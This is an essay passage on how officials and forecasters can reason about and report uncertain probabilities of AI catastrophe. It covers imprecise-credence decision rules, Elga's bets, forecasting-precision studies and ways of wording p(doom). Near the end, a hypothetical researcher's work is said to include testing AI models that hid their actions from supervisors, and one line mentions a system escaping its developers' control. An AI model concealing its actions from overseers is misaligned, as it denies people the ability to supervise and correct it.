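*Maximality* allows any option that no single alternative beats at every probability in the range. It allows doing nothing, which is best at 0.4%, and the full policy, which is best at 6%. It also allows the half measure, which is better than the full policy at 0.4% and better than doing nothing at 6%.

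*E-admissibility* allows only options that are best for at least one probability in the range. Doing nothing is best below 2%, and the full policy is best above it. At exactly 2%, both have an expected loss of 10 units, compared with 10.1 for the half measure. The half measure is therefore never best, so E-admissibility excludes it. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, notes that the two rules coincide when there are only two options.

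Troffaes also gives an argument for the stricter rule. If a government tossed a fair coin to choose between doing nothing and the full policy, its expected loss would be 2.4 at the low end and 29 at the high end, which is better than the half measure throughout the range. It seems odd to allow an option that is always worse than a coin toss between two others. But a government is unlikely to settle its AI policy by tossing a coin, and without that option the half measure may still look like a sensible compromise.

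Under *maximin expected utility*, the official compares each option's worst expected result and chooses the least bad. All three options do worst at 6%, where the full policy loses the least, so she would adopt it. In this example, maximin amounts to treating the top of the range as the probability. Someone whose range ran up to 50% would have to act as if the chance of catastrophe were 50%, and someone whose range ran from 0% to 100% would have to act as if catastrophe were certain.

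The result also depends on what she counts as a loss. If she counts only the difference the policy makes compared with doing nothing, the policy's worst result is −0.8 and doing nothing always scores zero, so under maximin she would do nothing. The other two rules avoid this problem because they compare the options at each probability separately. A defender of maximin can reply that she should count total losses, since the catastrophe would be just as real for a government that had done nothing. That seems correct, but an official who says she is "preparing for the worst case" could mean either calculation.

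Following maximin can even lead you to choose an option that E-admissibility rules out. In Troffaes's example, you know that a coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, and you choose among six bets. Under maximin, you take a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, even though for every probability in that range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff.

According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, all three rules reject an option if a rival does better at every probability in the range, and reduce to ordinary expected utility when the range is a single probability. If the official's range were 3% to 40%, each rule would require her to adopt the full policy.

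### When the rules give no verdict

With a range of 0.4% to 6%, maximality and E-admissibility permit the official either to adopt the full policy or to do nothing. They might still permit both options if the policy's cost changed. Adopting the policy would be better throughout the range only if it cost less than 0.2 units, and doing nothing would be better throughout only if it cost more than 3. Between those costs, which differ by a factor of 15, both rules leave the choice open. If the bottom of her range were one in a million, the upper cost would be 60,000 times the lower, and most policies that people are likely to debate would fall between them.

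According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jon Williamson complains that imprecise credences lead to paralysis when they give no verdict between options, which he takes as a sign that something is wrong with them. The encyclopedia replies that people adopted imprecise credences partly to represent options they cannot compare, so the lack of a verdict is intended.

"Neither" may be an accurate answer if the official asks which option her evidence supports, but it doesn't settle what she should do, because if she doesn't choose, she will end up doing nothing, which is one of the options. She has to decide on other grounds, such as who would pay for the policy and how easily a later government could reverse it. With a single figure of 3.2%, she might not have noticed that she needed such reasons. That figure came from giving 0.4% and 6% equal weight. If she had given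 6% a weight of only a fifth, her probability would have been about 1.5% and she would have rejected the policy.

A precise Bayesian can simplify this by asking how much weight each estimate deserves. The policy is worth adopting if 6% deserves more than about 29% of the weight. An official who feels unable to choose a probability for the catastrophe may still be able to judge whether the people at 6% are at least half as likely to be right as the people at 0.4%. If they are, the policy is justified.

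### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks the freedom these rules allow is worse than unhelpful. In his example, you give a range of 10% to 80% for the probability that it will rain tomorrow, and you care only about money. Someone tells you about two bets in advance, then offers them to you one right after the other.

- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

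If you take both bets, A and B, you gain $5 whether or not it rains. Anyone with an exact credence will take at least one, because A is favourable if the chance of rain is below 60%, B is favourable if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But your range extends from below 40% to above 60%. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility, applied to each bet separately, lets you refuse A and then B, so you can end up with nothing when you could have had a certain $5.

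Governments can make the same mistake. Suppose a second policy would speed up AI development, gaining 1.5 units but adding as much risk as the safety policy removes. This growth policy is worthwhile on its own only if the probability of catastrophe is below 3%. An official with a range of 0.4% to 6% may therefore reject the safety policy in March because the risk might be low, then reject the growth policy in April because the risk might be high. Adopting both would have left the risk unchanged and gained half a unit.

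A defender of ranges could try to prevent this with a stricter rule, such as always betting according to the middle of the range. The middle of 10% to 80% is 45%, so a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to determine an exact probability, it is strange that it would determine an exact price.

Elga also considers rules that connect the two choices. One would narrow your range to 60–80% once you refused A, so you would have to accept B. Under such a rule, putting on a raincoat could make you more confident of rain even though you had learned nothing about the weather. Another rule would let you refuse either bet alone but not both. Elga objects that B's possible gains and losses are the same whether or not you have refused A. If you care only about money and may refuse B when it is offered alone, he sees no reason you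 should have to accept it after refusing A.

Elga's argument turned out not to work against maximin. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains why. If you have accepted A, you will also accept B, because that guarantees you $5, while refusing B could leave you with an expected loss of $5. If you have refused A, you will also refuse B, because its worst expected result is −$7.50. If you know this in advance, you know that accepting A means taking both bets and refusing it means taking neither, so you take both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted the point but added that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

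Mahtani objects instead that this reasoning only works if you can predict what you will do about B, which people with imprecise credences often can't. She compares them to someone who glances at a large jar and has to say whether it contains at least 150 sweets. He will answer on a whim and might easily have answered differently. Someone with no exact credence about rain will be just as erratic about bets near the middle of her range. This objection to maximin is stronger for individuals than for governments, which can commit to a published rule.

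Other philosophers have proposed rules that require your choices to fit together. For example, Sarah Moss suggests that you act on one probability from your range at a time and seldom switch. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) shows a drawback of such rules. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", because in each case they know the odds of the bet they prefer. No exact probability supports both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. One of the main attractions of imprecise credences was that they could explain why these preferences might still be reasonable. Moss's rule forbids refusing both of Elga's bets, but for the same reason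 it can't justify this pair of preferences when the choices come one after the other.

The remaining reply is that refusing both bets might be acceptable. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga invites readers to accept his main premise, that refusing both would be irrational, without arguing for it. Most readers probably will accept it, at least when the person knows about both bets and wants only money. But someone who can't rank two jobs could go wrong in the same way over a series of choices, and that doesn't prove that any two jobs can be ranked.

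In a July 2026 online discussion of Elga's paper, one commenter proposed treating the bets as a single choice among four plans (A, B, both or neither) and eliminating "neither" because "both" always does better. This doesn't fully answer Elga, who asks why you must stick to the plan after refusing A, but it is sound advice for a government. An official whose estimate of AI risk is a wide range should consider proposals to slow AI down and speed it up together. Otherwise, she may reject a combination that would have been better whatever the risk is.

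### What a government owes its citizens

The discussion so far has left out an official's duty to justify her decisions to others. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government has to explain why it restricts what people may do, and that it should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to give anyone a reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using AI forecasts for their own decisions.

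Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a restriction on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. Everyone would share the expected benefit, but the burden would fall on the people and companies who rely on open models. If those people asked why they had to make the sacrifice, the government could only point to a forecaster's probability, which the forecaster could not justify with past cases or a tested theory. They conclude that current estimates cannot justify restricting AI development.

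Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who call for restrictions. They argue that because these people rely on high estimates, they have to defend those estimates, including against the suspicion of upward bias. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible downward biases, but say these would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used low estimates to argue for restricting freedom.

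They recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". For example, if the invented policy also prevented 1.2 units' worth of ordinary fraud, it would have a net benefit of 0.2 units even with no chance of catastrophe, and more at any higher probability. It would then be better than doing nothing under maximality, E-admissibility and maximin, and the government could justify it to people who think that talk of extinction is nonsense.

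As a requirement for *every* policy, though, this is very demanding, because each policy would have to be worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe were practically zero. The original policy, with no side benefits, fails that test. It would still fail if everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 50%, even though it would then gain 24 units. Narayanan and Kapoor say they distrust all the estimates, but an official who followed this advice strictly would make the same decisions as someone who was sure the risk was close to zero.

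A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is *high*. In the example, the full policy fails this test if the risk is 0.4%, and doing nothing fails it if the risk is 6%. Applied evenly, the requirement that policies work across the range gives the official no answer, as was the case with maximality. Narayanan and Kapoor get a definite answer only because they add a presumption against restrictions.

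That presumption can be defended as a way of breaking the tie. Restrictions are sure to burden identifiable people, and governments that may restrict anything they are unsure about can do a great deal of harm. But people who believe they are in danger can make a matching argument from legitimacy. They can complain that the government is letting companies expose them to that danger because of a controversial belief that the risk is small, which they too can reasonably reject. The possible mistakes also differ in size. Adopting the example's policy when the risk is 0.4% wastes 0.8 units, while failing to adopt it when the risk is 6% forgoes 2 units and may leave nobody to correct the mistake.

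The same reader asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. They promise an argument in a later essay, and that argument would have to meet the standard they set for other people's forecasts.

### From uncertainty to safety

Uncertainty about AI has led some people to a more relaxed conclusion. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody had much idea at the start what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, presented this as a call for humility about predictions. Cowen considered existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

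Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that it is a fallacy to conclude "it'll be fine" because "we have literally no idea how it could go". He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Uncertainty about what would happen next would not reassure anyone.

Alexander considers three better versions of the argument and rejects them all. The first is that, given the uncertainty, we should fall back on how rarely inventions have destroyed humanity. He replies that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor, which gives nearly the opposite answer. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1%. He replies that the aliens might also be scientists, missionaries or long dead, but thinking of more possibilities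 would not make the ship any safer. The third is that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with doctors early in the COVID pandemic who told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans, when nobody had yet done a study.

Alexander's own figure for extinction by AI was 33%, and he challenged Cowen to say what "distant possibility" meant as a percentage. He is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%, because that figure also depends on how one divides the possibilities. But he only needs to show that having no idea whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below 2% is no reason for an official to act as if it were below.

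Cowen has an argument that doesn't depend on uncertainty. He thinks destruction is much easier to describe than how a complicated society would adapt, so people become more pessimistic the longer they talk about the future of AI. If he is right, that is a reason to lower some estimates, but lowering one from 6% to below 2% would require evidence of how large this bias is.

Alexander's fallacy is to take the weakness of forecasts as evidence that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit it when they say that thin evidence cannot justify a restriction, because a government can lack justification for acting against a real danger.

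### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

In the example, the catastrophe causes a loss of 500 units, and the decision depends heavily on that number too. Some people think that extinction would be immeasurably worse than any other disaster because it would prevent all the lives that might have followed. If the loss were 500 billion units, the policy would be worthwhile at any probability above one in 50 billion. The official would no longer need to know whether the risk was 0.4% or 6%, but she would also have to take seriously almost any story about how humanity might end.

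Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God however unlikely his existence seems, because the possible reward is infinite. They worry that such reasoning would make existential risk everyone's top priority at all times, whatever the evidence.

The charge of Pascalian reasoning is a good objection to anyone who argues that the probability doesn't matter because the stakes are so high. But most published estimates of AI risk are not tiny. People don't call it a Pascalian mistake to replace a reactor part that has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a meltdown, and a 0.4% risk is 40 times as high. The policy in the example is also worth adopting at 6% with an ordinary, finite loss, without counting future generations.

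Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the problem remains even when the losses are finite. With billions of lives at stake, they write, even a 1% risk would have drastic implications, such as much higher spending on safety and perhaps a halt to AI development. A 1% chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of ten million lives. They take this as a reason to insist on a proper method for arriving at the 1%, but someone else could take it as a reason to act before such a method exists. This disagreement has little to do with Pascal, because both sides accept the multiplication and differ over whether the 1% is reliable enough to use.

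The larger the stakes, the more it matters whether the policy reduces the risk at all. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.4% and the policy removes a tenth of it, or 0.04 percentage points. If the policy also drove research to less careful developers and so added 0.05 points, it would raise the risk by 0.01 points overall. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 500 units, the expected loss would rise by 0.05 units, on top of the policy's price. If it meant a loss of 500 billion, the expected loss would rise by 50 million. An official who cares most about extinction therefore has the strongest reason to study what a restriction would do, which a p(doom) of 0.4% or 6% doesn't measure.

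## Ways of reporting the risk: exact figure, figure with its firmness, range, refusal

Real officials often get only words, rather than the percentage or range that the official in those examples always had. In 1961, before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this expected readers to take it as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

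*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) examines how much accuracy forecasters lose when they report in broad categories. It notes that foreign policy analysts often defend vague wording by saying that world politics is too complex for finer distinctions, and quotes one leading intelligence textbook's question about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction".

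Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasters gave percentages on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. Seven bins match a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". Three match low, moderate and high confidence, and two match verbs like "we judge", from which a reader learns only that the analyst thinks something is likely. With three bins, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83%.

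The table shows how much the Brier penalty grew on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Rounding forecasts into seven bins reduced accuracy more for better forecasters. The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their penalties were tiny to begin with. If a superforecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to about 7%, the middle of the lowest bin, makes the penalty nearly 13 times as large, but still only 0.005. On average, a superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, more than seven but far fewer than a hundred.

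Reporting in words probably loses more accuracy than these figures suggest, because they are calculated on the assumption that every reader takes a phrase to mean the middle of its bin, and Kennedy did not.

### Forecasts below 14%

The lowest of the seven bins runs from 0% to 14%, and many of the panel forecasts about AI fall inside it. The LEAP experts' 2% and the AI models' 6% for a global catastrophe by 2050 would both become 7%, the bin's midpoint, as would the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100. An official considering a policy that is worthwhile if the risk is above 2% would then adopt it whichever group she asked.

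In the tournament data, rounding in this bin raised superforecasters' median Brier penalty by 32%, compared with 1% for forecasts near the middle of the scale. For all forecasters together, the average penalty rose by 3.4%, but the median fell by 0.5%, and under the logarithmic score the median fell by 7.5%. Many people apparently say 0% or 1% too readily, and rounding their forecasts up to 7% protects them from a very large penalty when the unlikely event happens.

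Nobody knows which of these groups a forecaster of AI catastrophe resembles. Friedman and colleagues could measure the value of fine distinctions only because they knew the outcomes, which came an average of 76 days after the forecasts. They warn that their data can't describe forecasts several years ahead. If a person's estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood, as Carlsmith's did, some of its detail is noise, and leaving that detail out loses little information.

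The study does undermine the common argument that a p(doom)'s exact value must be meaningless because it comes from judgment. Many experienced analysts thought exact probabilities in world politics were obviously meaningless, and they were wrong. But this is only a reason to test whether a p(doom)'s exact value is informative, and no such test exists for AI catastrophe. The study also has little bearing on imprecise credences, because a rounded forecast is still a single number.

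### Saying how far the figure might move

Gregory Lewis, who writes about forecasting and ethics, thinks people should avoid rounding even when they are guessing. His example, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. Someone who guessed 12% on the spot may prefer to say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming to know more than they do. Lewis objects that this discards information without making the uncertainty clear, since a listener can't tell whether "10%" is a rough figure or an exact one.

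He would keep the 12% and say how resilient it is, for instance that five more hours of work would probably move it by six percentage points. He could also say he is 95% sure that the median superforecaster would answer between 0% and 45%.

A forecaster's possible revised estimates, weighted by their likelihood, still have to average out to his current one. In another of Lewis's sample wordings, a forecaster at 37% expects that an hour's thought would move him up or down by a factor of two. That is consistent only if he thinks halving to 18.5% is twice as likely as doubling to 74%. If he thought them equally likely, his estimate should already be about 46%.

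Lewis gives several arguments against rounding. Rounding errors carry forward into later calculations, so using 10% instead of 12% makes any product that includes it a sixth too low. Small differences can also be informative even when nobody can show that they are. Even a superforecaster probably can't reliably tell a 42% chance from a 43% chance, but the events she puts at 43% may still happen slightly more often than those she puts at 42%.

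He goes further and claims that rounding should never improve forecasts that contain some information. The results for the lowest bin count against this, at least for coarse rounding. A forecaster who knew that she said 1% too easily could correct for that without rounding. But she would need a record of past results to know this, and nobody has such a record for existential catastrophes.

Some people reply that no sensible decision should depend on whether a guess is 10% or 12%. Lewis partly agrees. He thinks the estimate deserves more work if a decision is that sensitive to it, but that the unrounded figure is still better to use when there is no time for that work. He doesn't recommend this much care for everything, and someone going into town can just say he'll be back in a quarter of an hour.

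Other people can also check a statement of resilience long before they can check the forecast itself, an advantage Lewis mentions only briefly. If a researcher says that a month's work could easily halve or double her p(doom), they can ask her again in a month. If she says this ten times and her estimate never moves, she was wrong about how unsettled it was. This would test how well she can predict changes in her own estimate, but the figure itself could still be wildly wrong.

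### People without a best guess

Lewis (2023) applies the same approach in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* to the harder problem of whether anyone can judge the very long-run effects of donating to a malaria charity. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population and so affect economic growth and much else. Lewis sees nothing falsely precise about giving an exact best guess and adding that he is deeply uncertain. In his view, if he thought for a thousand years and reached the same estimate, he should act on it, but it would be a mistake to think for only a few minutes about something so important. He therefore treats low resilience mainly as a reason to do more research.

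This is reasonable advice for somebody who has a best guess. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* defends people who don't. Its example is a person trying to work out whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower existential risk. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might let less careful developers catch up. After a lot of thought, she still can't say which effect is more likely to outweigh the other. If forced to choose, she would say that a pause lowers the risk, but that answer seems arbitrary to her.

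She might give a little weight to the signatories of an open letter supporting a pause. If their number grew from 34,000 to 40,000, she still wouldn't favour a pause, much as one extra red ball didn't settle the comparison with the urn. She has suspended judgment, so she has no figure and it makes no sense to ask how far it would move in five hours.

Lewis doubts that people are often in this position. He might think the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70%, but he usually finds one figure somewhat more plausible, and he can combine such impressions into an estimate. In December 2017, without looking anything up, he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. No country scheduled one. Someone whose range extended above 50% would have had no clear reason to bet against a referendum at even odds. Lewis reports that typical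 forecasters do better than chance on questions like this, including ones they know very little about.

He admits that his 10% came mostly from how rarely such referendums happen, and AI catastrophe has no comparable base rate. He replies that forecasters need judgement even when they have a base rate. Someone forecasting whether a White House chief of staff will last the year can look up staff turnover, but still has to judge how much to adjust for a rumour that he is in trouble. The two kinds of question are therefore more alike than they first seem. But forecasters know that their adjustments for rumours have some value because they have seen many such questions resolved. *Should you go with your best guess?* concludes that a good record in geopolitics does not settle how precise anyone's beliefs should be in an unfamiliar field, and that seems right for AI catastrophe.

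This objection does not refute Lewis's proposal as advice about reporting, a topic the essay explicitly sets aside. People with an exact credence can follow the proposal, but others need a different kind of report.

A third position is that resilience can serve some of the purposes for which other philosophers use ranges. In a thesis, Jakob Donskov argues that we should treat confidence as a combination of how high a credence is and how resilient it is. If you learn that you were badly short of sleep when you arrived at 12%, your range may widen on an imprecise view. On Donskov's view, you can stay at 12% with less resilience, and that loss can itself affect what it is rational to do.

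### Three kinds of confidence

An analyst who reports "12%, and another month's work wouldn't change it" may have a great deal of evidence, or may have none and not expect to find any. An estimate's resilience alone therefore doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Friedman and Zeckhauser avoid this problem in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* by dividing an analyst's confidence into three parts.

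- *Reliability of available evidence*: how far the judgment rests on evidence about the case, as opposed to the analyst's starting assumptions.
- *Range of reasonable opinion*: how widely she thinks sensible estimates could differ.
- *Responsiveness to new information*: how much she expects her estimate to change with further work, given the time and resources available.

The third is close to Lewis's resilience, and it can support the opposite conclusion from the other two. Any estimate of the probability of war between the United States and China by 2030 is largely speculation, and reasonable people will disagree about it. But more study is unlikely to change an analyst's view much before then.

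Friedman and Zeckhauser use two presidential decisions to show why the differences matter. In 2007, US analysts were virtually certain that a building in Syria was a reactor for a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the other parts of the programme. The CIA director told President Bush that he had only low confidence in the conclusion. Bush decided not to attack, partly because the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, which left time to learn more. President Obama faced more uncertainty and disagreement about whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. But by spring 2011 his officials had run out of ways to find out, and further delay might have let bin Laden escape.

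One of Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95%, and the CIA's deputy director put it at 60%. Some estimates were as low as 30% or 40%, and Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that one can always condense such a range into a clearer single estimate. An average would have been easier to use, but Obama also learned from asking why his advisers disagreed. The deputy director explained that the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

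To test whether people can use these distinctions, the researchers gave three imaginary decisions, including a hostage rescue, to 223 national security professionals studying at the US National War College. They randomly varied the stated probability and each of the three kinds of confidence, and all four affected the answers. Telling people that the assessment could change had about twice as much effect on whether they wanted to wait for more information as on their other judgments. In a second experiment, 1,000 people with no special training could also tell the three kinds apart when making forecasts.

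An honest speaker would usually have to say that the evidence on AI catastrophe is unreliable and that reasonable opinions vary widely. It is harder to judge how much estimates would respond to new information. Carlsmith raised his estimate considerably in about a year, while the participants in the adversarial collaboration expected to remain far apart in 2030 even after seeing their best indicators.

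### Refusing to give a number

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it. He said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that asking people for off-the-cuff numbers gives the false impression that the numbers matter a lot. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes him alongside a longer complaint by Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about AI but wants people to stop exchanging p(doom)s.

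Most of Yudkowsky's objections would apply even if the evidence were good. He wants probabilities that depend on what people do, and he points out that people who give the same number may expect very different outcomes. He thinks that forcing an intuition into a number can distort the intuition, and that most people lack the training to give a meaningful number. He also says that p(doom) has become a badge of identity, "some sort of weird astrological sign".

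Harford makes a related point about a large mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have left them unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Harford suggests they would have done better to hire a science-fiction writer. Similarly, if two people both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 12%, one might be worried about a race between companies and the other about a single system escaping its developers' control, and they would want different safeguards.

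Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Readers of the post liked the idea of discussing policies but found problems with the question. It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and the answer might be very different for an American regulator than for the signatories of a treaty. It also treats prevention as all or nothing, but a policy might cut the chance of extinction to 10% or to 1%, and it's unclear which would be enough. One reader compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France for 50 years.

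These complaints reintroduce probability, as does almost any decision about risk. Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that its chance of success is large enough to justify the cost. Suppose someone who refuses to give a p(doom) supports the earlier policy because of the risk from AI. That policy is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%. She rejects an equally effective version that costs ten times as much and is worthwhile only above 20%. If she accepts the example's other figures, she has in effect placed the risk between 2% and 20%.

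Such inferences can go wrong. She might disagree about how well the policy works, or reject the expensive version because of who would pay for it. *Should you go with your best guess?* similarly argues, in defence of suspending judgment, that a person can choose on other grounds without having a hidden estimate. But someone who gives the danger itself as her reason for a costly measure should be able to say roughly how likely the danger would have to be to justify the cost.

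Vague words also hide disagreement. Two people who both "take the risk seriously" might put it at 0.5% and 80% and never find out that they differ. Harford himself says Tetlock noticed that experts often make predictions too vague to count against them, such as that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis". A speaker who refuses to give a number can avoid this vagueness by giving her reasons and saying what would change her mind.

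Policies can also be easier to agree on than numbers, since someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support the cheaper policy. But when a policy is justified only above some probability that lies between their estimates, they may struggle to see why they disagree if they have agreed never to mention those estimates.

### Eight reports from one forecaster

Suppose a researcher, Ruth, has spent several years testing AI models, some of which hid their actions from the people supervising them. She has read the main arguments on both sides, but has no past cases or established theory to draw on. She gives a 60% chance that somebody will build superintelligence by 2050. If they do, she thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe by then is 30% with safety methods like today's and 10% with much better ones. She considers the two equally likely, so the average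 is 20%. If she ignores other routes to catastrophe, her overall estimate is 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. She thinks another month's work might halve or double that estimate, with halving twice as likely.

A journalist asks her how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2050. The last four answers in the table adapt Valentine's suggested wordings.

| Form | What Ruth says | What a headline might keep |
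|---|---|---|
| Bare figure | "12%." | "12%" |
| Figure with resilience | "12%, but another month's work could easily take me to 6% or 24%." | "12%" |
| Range | "From 3% to 30%, and my evidence doesn't favour any figure in between." | "As high as 30%" |
| Conditional figures | "If somebody builds superintelligence, 30% with today's safety methods and 10% with much better ones." | "30%" |
| Explained guess | "Nobody has a good model of this, and researchers disagree about the basics. If I had to pick a number, I'd say 12%." | "12%" |
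| Words | "There is a small but serious chance." | "Small but serious chance" |
| Survey result | "In a large survey in 2023, the median AI researcher said 5%." | "5%, say AI researchers" |
| Reasoned refusal | "I won't give a number, because nobody knows how to work one out. But the risk is far too high to leave to the companies." | "Far too high" |

The way Ruth words her estimate mostly affects whether she misleads people about how much she knows. Changing the wording can't make her belief less exact or answer the objection that her estimate is too high.

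The bare figure is the easiest to quote and to compare with a policy's threshold. Listeners learn nothing about where it came from or how firm it is, so it is open to all three charges. If Ruth adds its resilience, they learn that the figure is unsettled. They may still assume that a month's work would consist of measurement, so she should add that the 12% rests mainly on her own judgment. This largely meets the charge of misleading people, provided they hear the whole sentence. A philosopher who thinks the evidence supports no exact credence would still object to the 12%, and might also object to the 6% and 24%.

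The range is the only answer in the table that expresses an inexact belief. Ruth, as described here, can't honestly give it because she favours one figure, and saying "3% to 30%" to seem modest would hide her best guess. A colleague who really had suspended judgment could give that range and avoid the charge of believing something too exact, though she would still face the question of why it stops at 3% and 30%. She would also have to explain what kind of range it was, since listeners interpret ranges so differently. The colleague's answer would be enough for an official with a threshold of 2%, but not for one with a threshold of 10%.

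Ruth's conditional figures are the most informative about what people could do. They show that she thinks better safety methods would cut the risk by two-thirds, and someone who expects superintelligence much later can see that he might agree with her about everything else. But readers can't work out her overall estimate unless she also gives the 60% and the odds on better methods. Careless quotation also distorts conditional figures the most, because "30%" without its condition is two and a half times her overall estimate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's advice worries about this kind of mistake, in which people take an answer about one set of conditions as a forecast of what will happen. The charge of excessive exactness still applies too, since Ruth now has several unsupported numbers instead of one, and laying them out in steps may make them look more scientific.

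Valentine's explained guess gives listeners both the estimate and its origin, which is a good answer to the charge of misleading them. It still commits Ruth to an exact credence. The explanation and the number are also in separate sentences, so a reporter can easily quote only the number. "My guess is about 12%" would be harder to split, although reporters dropped the word "guess" when they repeated Hinton's "wild guess".

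The phrase "small but serious chance" will probably be quoted intact, and nobody will mistake it for the output of a model. Valentine accepts that it leaves out the estimate. Some readers will think Ruth means 1% and others 30%, so she avoids a misunderstanding about her evidence but creates one about the size of the risk.

The survey answer is accurate and easy to check, but it is a poor guide to what Ruth thinks. The 5% figure is less than half her own estimate, and the survey question had a different deadline or none at all. Listeners will tend to assume she agrees with a result she chose to mention. Valentine suggests also giving the survey's "error bars". The spread of the answers would help, but calling it an error bar would present disagreement between people as if it were measurement error.

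By refusing to give a figure, Ruth avoids implying that she has a method. But she still says that the risk is "far too high", which a sceptic can dispute just as he would dispute 12%. Valentine thinks such a refusal conveys hardly anything. It would convey more if Ruth named a measure she wanted governments to take and said how much it was worth paying for it. Listeners could then work out roughly how likely she thinks the catastrophe is, though few people reading a headline would try.
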